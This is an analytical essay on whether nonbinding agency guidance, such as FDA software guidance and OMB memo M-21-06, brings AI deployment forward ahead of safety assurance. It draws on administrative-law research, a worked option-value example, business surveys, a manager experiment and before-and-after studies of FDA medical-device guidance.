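# Does nonbinding regulatory guidance speed AI deployment ahead of safety assurance?

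## What nonbinding guidance is and what it can leave unexamined

Nonbinding guidance is advice that government agencies publish about how they interpret the law and plan to use their powers. AI companies encounter a lot of it because agencies often explain how older laws apply to AI instead of writing new rules. Such guidance can enable a company to sell a product that no one at the agency has examined.

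A company might develop software that reads a patient's records and suggests a diagnosis. An agency might publish a document telling developers that this type of software needs no review before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did for some programs in its 2026 guidance on medical software. Or it might study the company's test results and decide that the program is safe enough for a particular use. Either way, the company can start selling immediately. But when the agency only publishes the document, it has decided how far a statute reaches or how best to use its staff, and it may never have heard of the company.

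People easily confuse these two acts because the same agency performs both and the commercial result is the same. They may also infer that the agency thinks the risk is low, since it could have demanded evidence and chose not to. The agency often does think so about the type of product in general, but the document covers badly made programs of that type as well as well-made ones. Implied approval is a reader's mistaken belief that an agency has judged a product safe.

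### The main terms

Soft law, the broadest term here, covers any statement that sets expectations for conduct but that nobody can enforce in court, such as agency guidance, a company's voluntary commitments or an industry code of practice. Guidance is soft law issued by agencies. It explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its powers, and it creates no new legal duties. Sometimes an agency goes further and exercises enforcement discretion, announcing that it will not enforce a requirement that still legally applies. If the agency withdraws that announcement, companies that relied on it must meet the requirement or face enforcement.

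Premarket review is an agency's examination of a product's evidence before the company may sell the product. It is one way to get safety assurance, which means evidence that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use, examined by someone able to reject it. The examiner can be a government official, but also a hospital purchasing committee that can turn the product down or an outside auditor who can block its release. A product that skips premarket review may therefore still have safety assurance, depending on whether someone else examined the evidence, which has to be checked case by case. A company's own testing, however careful, does not count if the only people who see the results want to ship the product. Deployment means putting a product into real use, and uptake is how widely users then adopt it.

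### Why companies follow documents that do not bind them

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make policy, distinguishes guidance from binding rules. An agency that wants to bind companies must normally issue a legislative rule, which requires publishing a proposal and taking public comments on it, a slow and expensive process. The Act exempts from this process policy statements, in which an agency announces how it proposes to use its discretion, and interpretive rules, in which it explains how it interprets a statute or regulation. Agencies use this exemption heavily. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) cites estimates that the typical agency's guidance runs to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as its regulations.

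The price of the shortcut is that guidance binds neither the public nor the agency. A company may propose to do things differently, and the agency has to give the proposal fair consideration. (That is the settled position for policy statements. For interpretive rules the case law is a muddle, and many courts let an agency hold to them as firmly as to a legislative rule.)

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied how guidance works outside the courtroom. Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people across eight fields of regulation, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. About half worked in industry, a quarter in agencies and a fifth in advocacy groups and unions. He found that companies often face overwhelming practical pressure to do what guidance "suggests". He attributed this pressure far more to how Congress has built the regulatory schemes than to any plot by officials.

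Companies feel the most pressure to follow guidance when they need the agency's consent. A drug maker with a pending application, facing an uncertain outcome and a costly delay, will do whatever the agency appears to want. One lawyer who had worked at the FDA recalled that the agency issued about twenty guidance documents after a 2006 rule on drug labelling, and that everybody knew companies would have to follow them. Companies under continuous supervision follow guidance to build up trust in case an inspector finds a violation, since nobody complies perfectly with a complicated body of law. Compliance officers push the same way, because their training and careers incline them towards good relations with the regulator. Companies also fear enforcement, and that fear grows with the chance of detection, the cost of fighting a case even if the company wins, the chance of losing and the size of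 the penalty.

Guidance has little influence where these pressures are weak. Examples from Parrillo's interviewees included workplace safety regulation of most employers and consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. A chatbot that needs no federal permit before release looks more like those cases than like a new drug, so AI companies may not follow federal guidance the way drug makers do.

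The study is good evidence of how guidance works in practice, but its interviews can't show what share of companies follow what share of guidance. Parrillo found people by referral, starting with well-connected contacts of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, and he kept the conversations open-ended. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 had previously worked in one.

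### When guidance asks for less

All of these pressures arise when an agency uses guidance to demand something of companies. But companies act on guidance that exempts products from review, which Parrillo calls deregulatory guidance, because it gives them latitude they want.

Courts have tried to limit nonbinding guidance. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court struck down FDA guidance that set levels of food contamination below which the agency would not bring enforcement actions against producers. The court held that the FDA had bound itself to those levels without notice and comment, which would have allowed people whom contaminated food might harm to take part. The case illustrates the difference between declining to act and finding something safe, since food with too little contamination for the agency to sue over may still be unsafe to eat.

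Agencies have often responded to such rulings by stating more emphatically that their guidance is not binding, rather than by writing binding rules. Under FDA regulations, guidance now binds neither the public nor the FDA, and staff may depart from it with good reason and a supervisor's agreement. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Parrillo that the agency avoids absolute promises by using "weaselly words" such as "highly likely".

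Parrillo doubts that the disclaimers do much for the people the court had in mind, and the argument is persuasive. A disclaimer leaves the agency free to treat a company more strictly than the guidance suggests. But somebody has to ask for the stricter treatment, and most inspections and permit decisions involve no patient or consumer group. Neil Eisner, for years a senior lawyer at the Department of Transportation, had never heard of an advocacy group joining an individual enforcement case there, although such groups took part when the department was drafting rules or guidance. Parrillo therefore favours public comment on deregulatory guidance before an agency adopts it. Without that, companies will complain about guidance they find too strict, but the people who bear the risk of lax guidance may not know that it exists.

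### What each instrument promises

The weight a document can carry depends largely on what the agency examined before issuing it. The table shows the usual case for five instruments, though particular statutes add exceptions.

| Instrument | What the agency examined | What it promises | Can the agency withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive guidance | The statute and regulations, and perhaps a type of product | Nothing enforceable; it sets out the agency's current reading of the law | Yes, without notice and comment |
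| Enforcement discretion | The risks of a type of product, weighed against the agency's priorities | That the agency does not intend to enforce a named requirement for now; the requirement still applies | Yes |
| Voluntary framework | General practices for managing risk; no company's product | Nothing, unless some other law rewards companies for following it | Yes, and companies can stop following it too |
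| No-action letter | One company's own description of what it plans to do | That agency staff will not recommend enforcement over that plan | Yes in law, though agencies rarely go back on one |
| Authorisation of a product | The evidence for one product and one stated use | That the company may sell the product for that use | Yes, usually through a formal procedure |

A statute can require an agency to write a voluntary framework without requiring companies to follow it. Congress ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop and update a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an inventory of federal AI requirements by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

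The right-hand column makes the revocable instruments look less dependable than they are. A no-action letter from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission gives a company very little legal protection in court, yet the Commission appears never to have proceeded against a recipient who relied on one in good faith. The environmental counsel of a large company told Parrillo that EPA guidance protects against enforcement "98%" of the time. So a company can sensibly plan a launch around such a document, even though it guarantees nothing. This dependability also makes the documents look like approval to outsiders, especially no-action letters, because each one responds to a single company about a single plan.

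### How US policy came to favour guidance for AI

The preference for nonbinding guidance is official policy and predates the current generation of AI. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI, directing the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise agencies on regulating the technology. On 17 November 2020 OMB's director, Russell Vought (2020), issued memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. He told agencies to avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary.

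Vought listed alternatives for agencies that decide against a new rule. They could issue guidance or testing frameworks for their sector, and should do so "where a lack of regulatory clarity may impede innovation". They could also run pilot programmes with waivers and safe harbours, or rely on voluntary standards and frameworks. He also asked agencies to set up channels for companies to ask how an agency interprets its existing rules.

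In the memo, Vought named safety and security among his ten principles, accepted that regulation can build public trust by reducing accidents, and wanted the approach to vary with the degree of risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which called the framework "light-touch", noted that the final version added public health, safety and security to the risks for agencies to assess. But the memo's default is not to regulate. An agency that wants to regulate must show a need and avoid holding AI to what Vought called an impossibly high standard.

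M-21-06 still seems to apply. It outlasted the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. That April, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set rules for the government's own use of AI and, in a footnote, referred agencies to M-21-06 for AI outside government. In September, GAO listed M-21-06 among the guidance documents that place AI requirements on agencies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, does not address the regulation of private AI, and no memo on OMB's list up to 24 June 2026 has a title indicating that it replaces or rescinds the 2020 memo.

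Its practical force is harder to judge. Vought wrote it for "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn specialised tasks, two years before general-purpose chatbots became widely used. Each agency with relevant powers owed OMB a plan by May 2021, but when GAO later checked 23 agencies against a set of AI requirements that included this planning, ten had met all of theirs and twelve had met only some. The attitude behind the guidance has lasted. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the unveiling on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

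Britain took a similar approach, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) addressed its advice to regulators, who could then choose whether to advise companies. DSIT's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024) sets out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles are voluntary and do not override existing law, and regulators decide how to consider them. Under the safety principle, DSIT suggested that regulators stress the importance of risk assessments by developers and deployers, but this gives nobody a new power to reject an assessment. DSIT did guard against implying approval in one place, by stating that it was not endorsing any of the technical standards it mentioned. The document dates from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government,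 so it shows British policy in early 2024 but not necessarily since.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Whether guidance speeds AI deployment ahead of safety assurance is three separate questions, and a good answer to one may not help answer the others.

Testing whether guidance brings deployment forward requires comparing launch dates or investment decisions with and without guidance, and separating the effect of regulatory clarity from that of leniency. Regulatory clarity is how well a company can predict which rules apply to its product, and a clear rule can be strict. Leniency means that the agency requires less. An exemption from review can provide both at once, so an increase in new products afterwards does not show which one caused it. Vought gave lack of clarity as the reason for issuing guidance, but the waivers and safe harbours on his list are forms of leniency.

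Launch dates alone cannot show whether deployment runs ahead of safety assurance, because the evidence for a product that launched earlier may have been examined earlier too. Researchers would need a record for each product of what evidence existed on the day of sale, who had examined it, and what later examination found. Whether assurance came late is also a separate question from whether the product caused harm, since a product sold before anyone had examined the evidence may still turn out to be safe.

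Guidance can displace binding rules if lawmakers or agencies delay, weaken or drop a safety requirement because the guidance exists. The evidence for this is political: bills, votes, agency agendas and the reasons officials gave at the time. Firm answers will be rare, because they depend on comparing what happened with a rule that nobody wrote. Guidance can also be a step towards a rule, and Vought suggested that data from pilot programmes could inform later rulemaking.

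The answers to these questions can differ. Guidance may reduce the pressure on a legislature without changing launch dates, because companies would have sold the product anyway. Or it may speed up products whose makers already had sound, independently examined evidence and were only waiting to learn which rules applied.

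## Why clarity might speed adoption, and what companies say

In standard economic theory, a company might hold back a finished product until it knows which rules will apply, because launching costs money it can't get back and a later rule could change what the product earns. By waiting, it can learn the rule first and spend the money only if the product still looks worthwhile. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting. A company that launches today gives up that benefit, so waiting may be the better choice even if launching would make money on average.

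### A worked example

Suppose launching a product costs a company 100, which it can't recover. The product will be worth 150 if regulators adopt no strict rule and 70 if they adopt one, and the company thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If the company launches now, the product will be worth 110 on average, for an average profit of 10.

Now suppose the company will know in a year whether the strict rule is coming. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of learning that there is no strict rule, in which case it launches and makes 50. Otherwise, it drops the product and loses nothing. The average is 25, which the company discounts at 10% (dividing by 1.1) to 22.7 because profit next year is worth less than profit today. The company therefore waits, giving up a little by being late but avoiding the loss of 30 it would take if it launched now and the strict rule then arrived.

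Guidance affects the decision to launch or wait by changing the odds of a strict rule. If *p* is the chance of a strict rule, launching now yields 50 − 80*p* on average and waiting yields 50(1 − *p*)/1.1. The two are equal when *p* is 5/38, so launching now has the higher average return only if *p* is below about 13%.

| Chance of a strict rule | Average profit from launching now | Average profit from waiting a year | Better choice |
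|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −30 | 0 | Drop the product |
| 50% | 10 | 22.7 | Wait |
| 20% | 34 | 36.4 | Wait |
| 10% | 42 | 40.9 | Launch now |
| 0% | 50 | 45.5 | Launch now |

Guidance that cuts the chance from 50% to 20% more than triples the average profit from launching now, but it doesn't change the launch date. A further cut to 10% brings the launch forward by a year. Real companies differ in their costs and their guesses about regulators, so the same guidance would probably lead some to launch earlier while others keep waiting.

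The example also separates clarity from leniency, and shows that most of the company's gain comes from leniency. If the agency leaves the odds alone but announces its decision today, the company has an even chance of launching or dropping the product now instead of next year. The same products reach the market, only sooner, and the company gains very little (25 on average, against 22.7 from waiting). If the agency instead promises that no strict rule will come, the company makes 50 for certain, and the products that a strict rule would have stopped also go on sale.

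A clear, strict rule ends this project, because launching would cost 100 and the product would be worth only 70. If the product were worth 110 under the strict rule, launching would be profitable under either rule and the company would have no reason to wait. In this model, legal uncertainty delays only the products that one of the possible rules would make unprofitable. Some of those products may be unable to meet a sensible safety requirement at a reasonable cost.

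Guidance that an agency can easily withdraw speeds adoption less, because companies have to account for the chance of withdrawal. If guidance rules out a strict requirement, but a company sees a one-in-five chance that the next administration will scrap the guidance and impose one, the company falls in the 20% row and waits. Frazier's 2025 essay *Clear Rules, Bold Innovation* describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took down web pages that advised companies on chatbots, children's privacy and the use of voice recordings to train AI. Frazier argues that investors may hesitate as a result, though he offers no investment figures. He also argues that a White House plan resting on an executive order has the same weakness, since any president can revoke the order. Companies may, however, see less risk than the legal position implies, given Parrillo's finding that agencies rarely go back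 on some kinds of nonbinding assurance.

In the model, the company has reason to wait only if it would learn something by waiting. If an agency could withdraw its guidance in any year, and a year's delay would reveal nothing about whether it will, the company should launch whenever the average profit is positive. In this example, that means whenever the chance of a strict rule is below 62.5%.

Waiting may also cost an AI company more than 10% a year. If rivals or newer models would cut the product's value from 150 to below 122 within the year, the company should launch now, even with a 50% chance of a strict rule. The same is true if it could recover more than about 95 of the 100 it spent by pulling the product when a strict rule came. So the example fits a diagnostic program that needs expensive trials and hospital contracts better than it fits a new chatbot feature, which a company can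 switch off quickly.

While companies wait for legal clarity, they can also learn about a technology's risks. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) draws on theoretical work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which gradual adoption of a risky technology is best because early use reveals how dangerous it is before everyone depends on it. Guidance can remove a company's legal reason to wait without removing its safety reason. If the company would have used that time for testing, some of the testing may now happen after launch or never.

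### Legal uncertainty in surveys of companies

In the model, legal uncertainty can delay a launch. The most common way to find out how often this happens in practice has been to ask companies.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks businesses that considered but did not adopt AI what their reasons were. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports the 2025 figures for enterprises with at least ten people. The most common reason was a lack of relevant expertise, cited by 70%, followed by a lack of clarity about the legal consequences (54%) and concerns about breaching data protection and privacy (53%). Only 18% said AI would not be useful to them.

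That 54% covers only firms that had considered AI, which BCCI puts at 11.1% of EU enterprises in a companion article. These must be firms that considered AI but had not adopted it, because Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) puts actual users at 20% of enterprises. Firms that cite unclear legal consequences therefore make up about 6% of all enterprises. Euronews (2026), reporting an analysis of the same year's data on a wider base of businesses, gives 7.5% for legal uncertainty, slightly behind privacy at 8.0% and ahead of a lack of data at 6.5%.

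Neither number measures the share of firms that would adopt AI if the law became clearer. The shares add up to far more than 100%, so many firms gave several reasons, and guidance that clarified the law for a firm could still leave it without anyone who understands AI. The wording is also ambiguous, because a manager who worries about "legal consequences" may be unsure what the law requires or may simply dislike it. And most of these firms would be buying AI for their own use, which is a different decision from when to sell an AI product.

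Adoption has also grown quickly despite the uncertainty. Eurostat put the share of users at 8.1% in 2023, and it more than doubled in two years. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, holds Europe back less than shortages of capital and skills do. That fits the survey's ranking, at least for skills.

British financial firms are a useful comparison because regulators supervise them closely. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) presents the fourth survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers. The Bank found that 58% of firms used AI in 2022 and 75% in 2024, and the 2026 figure is 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). The respondents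 may have differed between surveys, but these figures suggest that legal doubt has not kept the industry away from AI.

The firms are more hesitant about how much they let AI do. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports the 2026 results. Of the firms surveyed, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The results are self-reported, and about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire.

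In the same survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A bank that buys software is well placed to examine the evidence and refuse the product, but if it mostly takes the seller's word, the sale adds little safety assurance, however strict the bank's regulator is in other respects.

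Academic work treats the law as a moderately important factor in AI adoption. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, looked at ten earlier papers on why organisations adopt AI. All ten mentioned problems with the quality or availability of data. The five that raised regulation described a lack of suitable regulation and data governance, and four papers mentioned the aim of saving money or time. Yu, Fleming and colleagues propose that accuracy, the difficulty of reorganising work and the risks of the technology set the pace of adoption at the largest listed US companies. Legal uncertainty is not among their three main explanations, but they did not test those explanations against it.

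Surveys from interested parties give the law a much larger role. *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, by the trade association ACT | The App Association, reports from the association's own survey that 58% of EU and UK developers had delayed launches because of regulation, and that more than a third had downgraded features. Unlike Eurostat's question, this survey covers launches. But it would count a developer as delayed whether they spent two months meeting a clear requirement or two months guessing at an unclear one, and guidance that merely clarified the law would help only in the second case.

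In a survey of 300 US business leaders by the law firm Littler, 84% expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026). But leaders who expect to be affected won't necessarily postpone a product, and some may have expected the changes to help.

### An experiment with managers

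An experiment avoids some of these problems, because researchers decide who hears about regulation and can compare their answers with those of people who don't. Lee, Larsen and colleagues ran one online in August 2019 with US managers in health care, transport and retail, and reported it in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019). They collected 2,610 responses and kept 1,245, after removing people who were not managers, worked in firms with fewer than 50 employees or had not paid full attention.

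All the managers read a short passage about the spread of AI. The control group then read about bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. The other four groups, of roughly 250 people each, read about regulation instead. Afterwards the managers gave the number of business processes, from zero to ten or more, in which they would adopt AI in the following year, and divided an imaginary AI budget among six kinds of spending. The table gives each group's difference from the control group.

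| What the managers read about | Processes in which they planned to use AI | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make firms report on their AI systems | −0.55 | +3.0 points |
| Their own industry's agency and its approach to AI | −0.39 (not significant) | +2.2 points (weakly significant) |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | −0.62 | +2.7 points (weakly significant) |
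| California's new consumer privacy law | −0.44 | +0.4 points (not significant) |

Managers planned to use AI in 3.4 processes on average, so the bill reduced planned use by about 16% and the reminder of existing law reduced it by about 18%. The drop came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million.

The result for existing law matters most here, because much guidance explains how existing laws apply to AI. Reading about existing law made managers more cautious. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that such reminders can worsen uncertainty. That seems plausible, because the managers read that the law "may require" them to avoid negligence and that they "could face liability". A passage like this raises a manager's estimate of the legal risk without explaining how to reduce it. Guidance with worked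 examples of what is and is not allowed might have had the opposite effect, but the experiment didn't test any.

Lee and colleagues conclude that rules from a specific agency discourage managers less than a general law does, but their estimates are too imprecise to show this. The two effects differ by 0.17 of a process, and each has a standard error of about 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

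One part of the experiment did involve soft law. Some transport managers read that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, their industry's regulator, preferred voluntary guidance to regulations that might stifle innovation. Their adoption plans did not change significantly, but neither did those of transport managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act or any of the other laws, so the preference for voluntary guidance can't be the explanation. Each group also had only about 46 transport managers, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

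All four groups rated safety and accidents as more important than the control group did, but the experiment did not measure whether they would spend more on safety, because the budget question had no category for safety or ethics. Its six categories were research and development, hiring, training, buying AI packages, computing and data, and developing an AI strategy to fit the company's overall business strategy. The extra money for strategy came mostly out of training and purchases. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, describes this as strategy "including ethical issues", which goes beyond what the question asked. Real companies may well respond by spending on safety, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that staff often cite expected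 regulation to win funding for such work.

It is also old. The managers answered more than three years before ChatGPT came out, when the bill was a few months old and California's privacy law had not taken effect. Today, a manager who uses AI every day, and whose competitors do too, might react much less to a paragraph about liability.

Later experiments have tested different questions. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. A video about AI displacing workers cut intended adoption and advocacy of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect, while one about productivity had no significant effect on average. Neither video was about regulation, so managers seem to pull back on hearing any kind of bad news about AI. Some of the drop in 2019 may have been the same reaction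 and had little to do with legal uncertainty. In Denmark, *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025) did test the effect of giving managers information about AI regulation, but it measured which policies they favoured, not whether they would adopt AI.

All these studies record what people say they will do. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a survey experiment with German tax advisers, information about automation raised plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers then linked the answers to job advertisements from April to August 2025 and found no change in the vacancies that the firms posted. Firms can adopt AI without changing their hiring, so this doesn't prove that the plans were empty, but it shows that survey answers can shift without any change in a decision that outsiders can observe. Launch dates and loan records are better evidence, and researchers have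 used them to study guidance on medical devices and bank lending.

### What industry asked the White House for

In 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to identify federal laws, regulations and procedures that unnecessarily hold back AI. It listed lack of regulatory clarity as one of five categories of possible barrier, alongside regulatory mismatch (rules that assume a human is doing the work), structural incompatibility, direct hindrance and organisational factors. The request invited complaints, and companies that found a rule useful had little reason to reply. The replies are therefore good evidence of what industry wants, but weak evidence of how much each barrier matters.

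Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked for clarity and leniency in the same letter, often in neighbouring sentences. He wanted the FDA to publish up-to-date examples and set up a quick way to confirm that a piece of software falls outside its rules. These are requests for clarity, because a company could still be told that its software is regulated. But he also wanted safe harbours for lenders whose AI models make credit refusals hard to explain, and carve-outs for lower-risk models at banks, which would reduce what the law requires. In the worked example, clarity corresponds to an earlier announcement and leniency to better odds, which are worth far more.

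He also argued in his letter that federal guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models slows the use of AI by requiring extensive documentation even for low-risk tools. He wrote that the guidance "acts as de facto regulation" and complained that it was ambiguous. He blamed the FDA's enforcement discretion on electronic records in the drug industry for "a patchwork of compliance expectations" and asked the agency to repeal the outdated provisions. A cautious company may keep complying with provisions the agency has chosen not to enforce.

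The letter gives no measurements of delay for banks or medical software. Richards reports that close to 60% of small businesses already use generative AI, so any general obstacle to adoption must be fairly weak. His argument is stronger for heavily regulated products, where a company needs an agency's consent or deals regularly with its inspectors.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that favours light regulation, applied the value of waiting to regulators. It argues that rules are hard to undo, so an agency that doesn't yet know how AI will develop should hold off on new ones, apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and use waivers and pilot programmes to gather evidence. The reasoning is sound but leaves out two drawbacks of waiting. Some harms are also hard to undo, so the same reasoning supports delaying deployment. And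 while the regulator waits, companies still don't know what rule will come, the same uncertainty that made the company in the example hold back.

ICLE's main precedent, a 2004 law, deals with the second cost in a way that guidance cannot. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. The ban was to last eight years, but Congress later extended it to 2023. The agency went on licensing launches, and operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing. Companies could plan around the ban because only Congress could repeal it. ICLE credits the law with helping to create today's commercial space industry, including reusable rockets and lunar landers. But much of that industry carries no passengers, so other causes must have contributed substantially.

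### The case for leaving some uncertainty

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that some legal uncertainty is necessary, whereas companies' letters treat it as purely harmful. The paper's example is the EU's AI Act, which sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the technical detail to later standards. Nobody can fully specify in advance what such a requirement means for every system. It has to be translated into tests that a program can pass or fail, and according to the paper, developers, auditors, standards bodies and regulators do this by experimenting and arguing over the results.

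The law pushes companies to change how they design and test their systems. National authorities, standards bodies and the EU's AI Office collect what the companies learn and pass it to the European Commission, which can then adjust the detailed rules or propose amendments. Some of this happens in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision. If regulators fix the details too early, this learning stops, and everyone is left with tests based on early guesses. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still want legal certainty in the long run, and they accept that uncertainty makes companies hesitate to invest.

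This argument is theoretical, and it gives no way to tell a useful amount of uncertainty from a harmful one. A start-up gains little from the process if it runs out of money while the standards bodies deliberate. But the argument does identify a drawback of giving companies a quick answer, which is that an agency learns less if it settles a question before anyone has tested real products against it.

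The argument also depends on a binding law. Companies in the EU have to work out what "accurate" or "robust" means for their systems because they will have to demonstrate it. When guidance exempts a product from review, the developer has no such requirement to interpret and doesn't need to show a regulator its test results. An agency that wants to learn from exempt products has to get evidence some other way, for instance by making the exemption conditional on reporting.

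## Comparisons before and after guidance in medical devices and bank lending

Researchers study how companies respond to guidance by comparing approval times or loans before and after an agency issues it. A change after guidance may have other causes, so the better studies also follow a comparison group that the guidance did not cover.

Suppose reviews of one type of heart device take 15 months on average before the FDA publishes guidance and 9 months afterwards. Over the same years, the average for similar devices without guidance falls from 15 months to 11. Something other than guidance, perhaps extra staff, probably explains four months of the six-month drop, which leaves two months as the effect of the guidance. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the guidance, review times would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can't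 observe that, so they check whether the two groups' review times changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

Before-and-after comparisons need to account for earlier trends because an improvement can start before the policy credited with it. In 2002 Congress introduced fees for device makers in order to speed up FDA reviews. According to the Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act on FDA Review Times for Medical Devices*, the law had no significant effect on review times, which had already been improving for a decade.

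Agencies also choose when to act, and they may act because an industry is about to change anyway. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed the rules for particular types of medical device. When manufacturers had petitioned for the change, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run effect was more than twice as large as when the FDA acted on its own. Companies probably petition when they have new products on the way, so some of those patents would have been filed regardless. Researchers could easily overestimate the effect of AI guidance in the same way if agencies write it for products that companies are already keen to sell.

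### Guidance on how to pass a review

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, measured how long the FDA took to approve high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. Companies must pass premarket review before selling these devices, and they often don't know in advance what evidence the agency will accept. New drugs normally go through three phases of randomised trials, but device regulations allow many kinds of study because one design could hardly suit both pacemakers and breast implants. Stern describes how Acorn Cardiovascular expected in 2002 to win approval soon for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

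Stern's main data cover 847 devices submitted for approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts them into 249 product codes, which are narrow categories such as drug-eluting stents (small metal tubes that hold an artery open and release medication). The first device in a code spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the first device submitted after its approval. The delay matters because the first device has the market to itself for only 3.8 years on average. Stern roughly estimates the loss at 8% of the product's lifetime revenue. Nearly all of the delay falls on the first company, and small private firms seem less willing to go first, though the samples behind this last finding are small.

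One possible explanation is that the FDA needs time to understand a new technology. Stern tested this with about 180 heart devices, using the fact that the FDA sometimes opens a new product code for a redesigned version of a familiar device. It had been approving implantable defibrillators since 1984, for example, but some models from 1997 onwards went into new codes. Being first in a code added 5.3 to 7.2 months, even after she allowed for whether the FDA had approved that general kind of device before. The FDA's familiarity with the technology made no detectable difference, but the estimate of its effect has a standard error of more than five months, so unfamiliar technology may well slow reviews too. It can't explain the delay for familiar devices in new codes, however, which Stern attributes to neither the applicant nor the FDA knowing what an application should contain or how the FDA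 should judge it.

If she is right, reviews should get faster once the FDA publishes its criteria. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published criteria for nine product codes in four guidance documents. Average approval times were shorter afterwards in all four groups.

| Devices | Date of guidance | Average approval time before (months) | Average approval time after (months) | Applications, before and after |
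|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |

These are raw averages. To allow for other changes, Stern matched each of the 64 applications with two for heart devices that had no guidance, choosing ones with a similar year of submission, order of entry and history of approval times. By this comparison, guidance shortened reviews by 6.1 months, or about 41%. In the abstract of the published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she keeps the 34% figure for first entrants but describes the effect of guidance only as a meaningful reduction.

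The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance, and two-thirds of the 64 were for intravascular stents. Using statistical controls without matching, Stern estimated a drop of 10 months, larger than the raw drop in any of the four groups. With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

Two other problems probably exaggerate the effect. In her main analysis, Stern left out applications submitted after 2007 because recent data include only those the FDA approved quickly. But every application in the "after" group dates from 2008 or later, so the group may be missing the slow ones. The FDA also reports that its device reviews got steadily worse from 2002 to 2010 and then improved, so some applications in the "after" group probably benefited from the general improvement in reviews. Matching by year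 of submission should remove part of both distortions, provided the matched applications were close in time.

Stern measures approval time from the date a company submits its application. If guidance recommends more tests, the company may spend longer preparing and then pass through review faster because the application is complete. The faster approvals in the study therefore don't necessarily mean that patients got devices sooner. The study also covers only approved devices, so it can't show whether guidance encouraged more companies to apply or led some to give up early.

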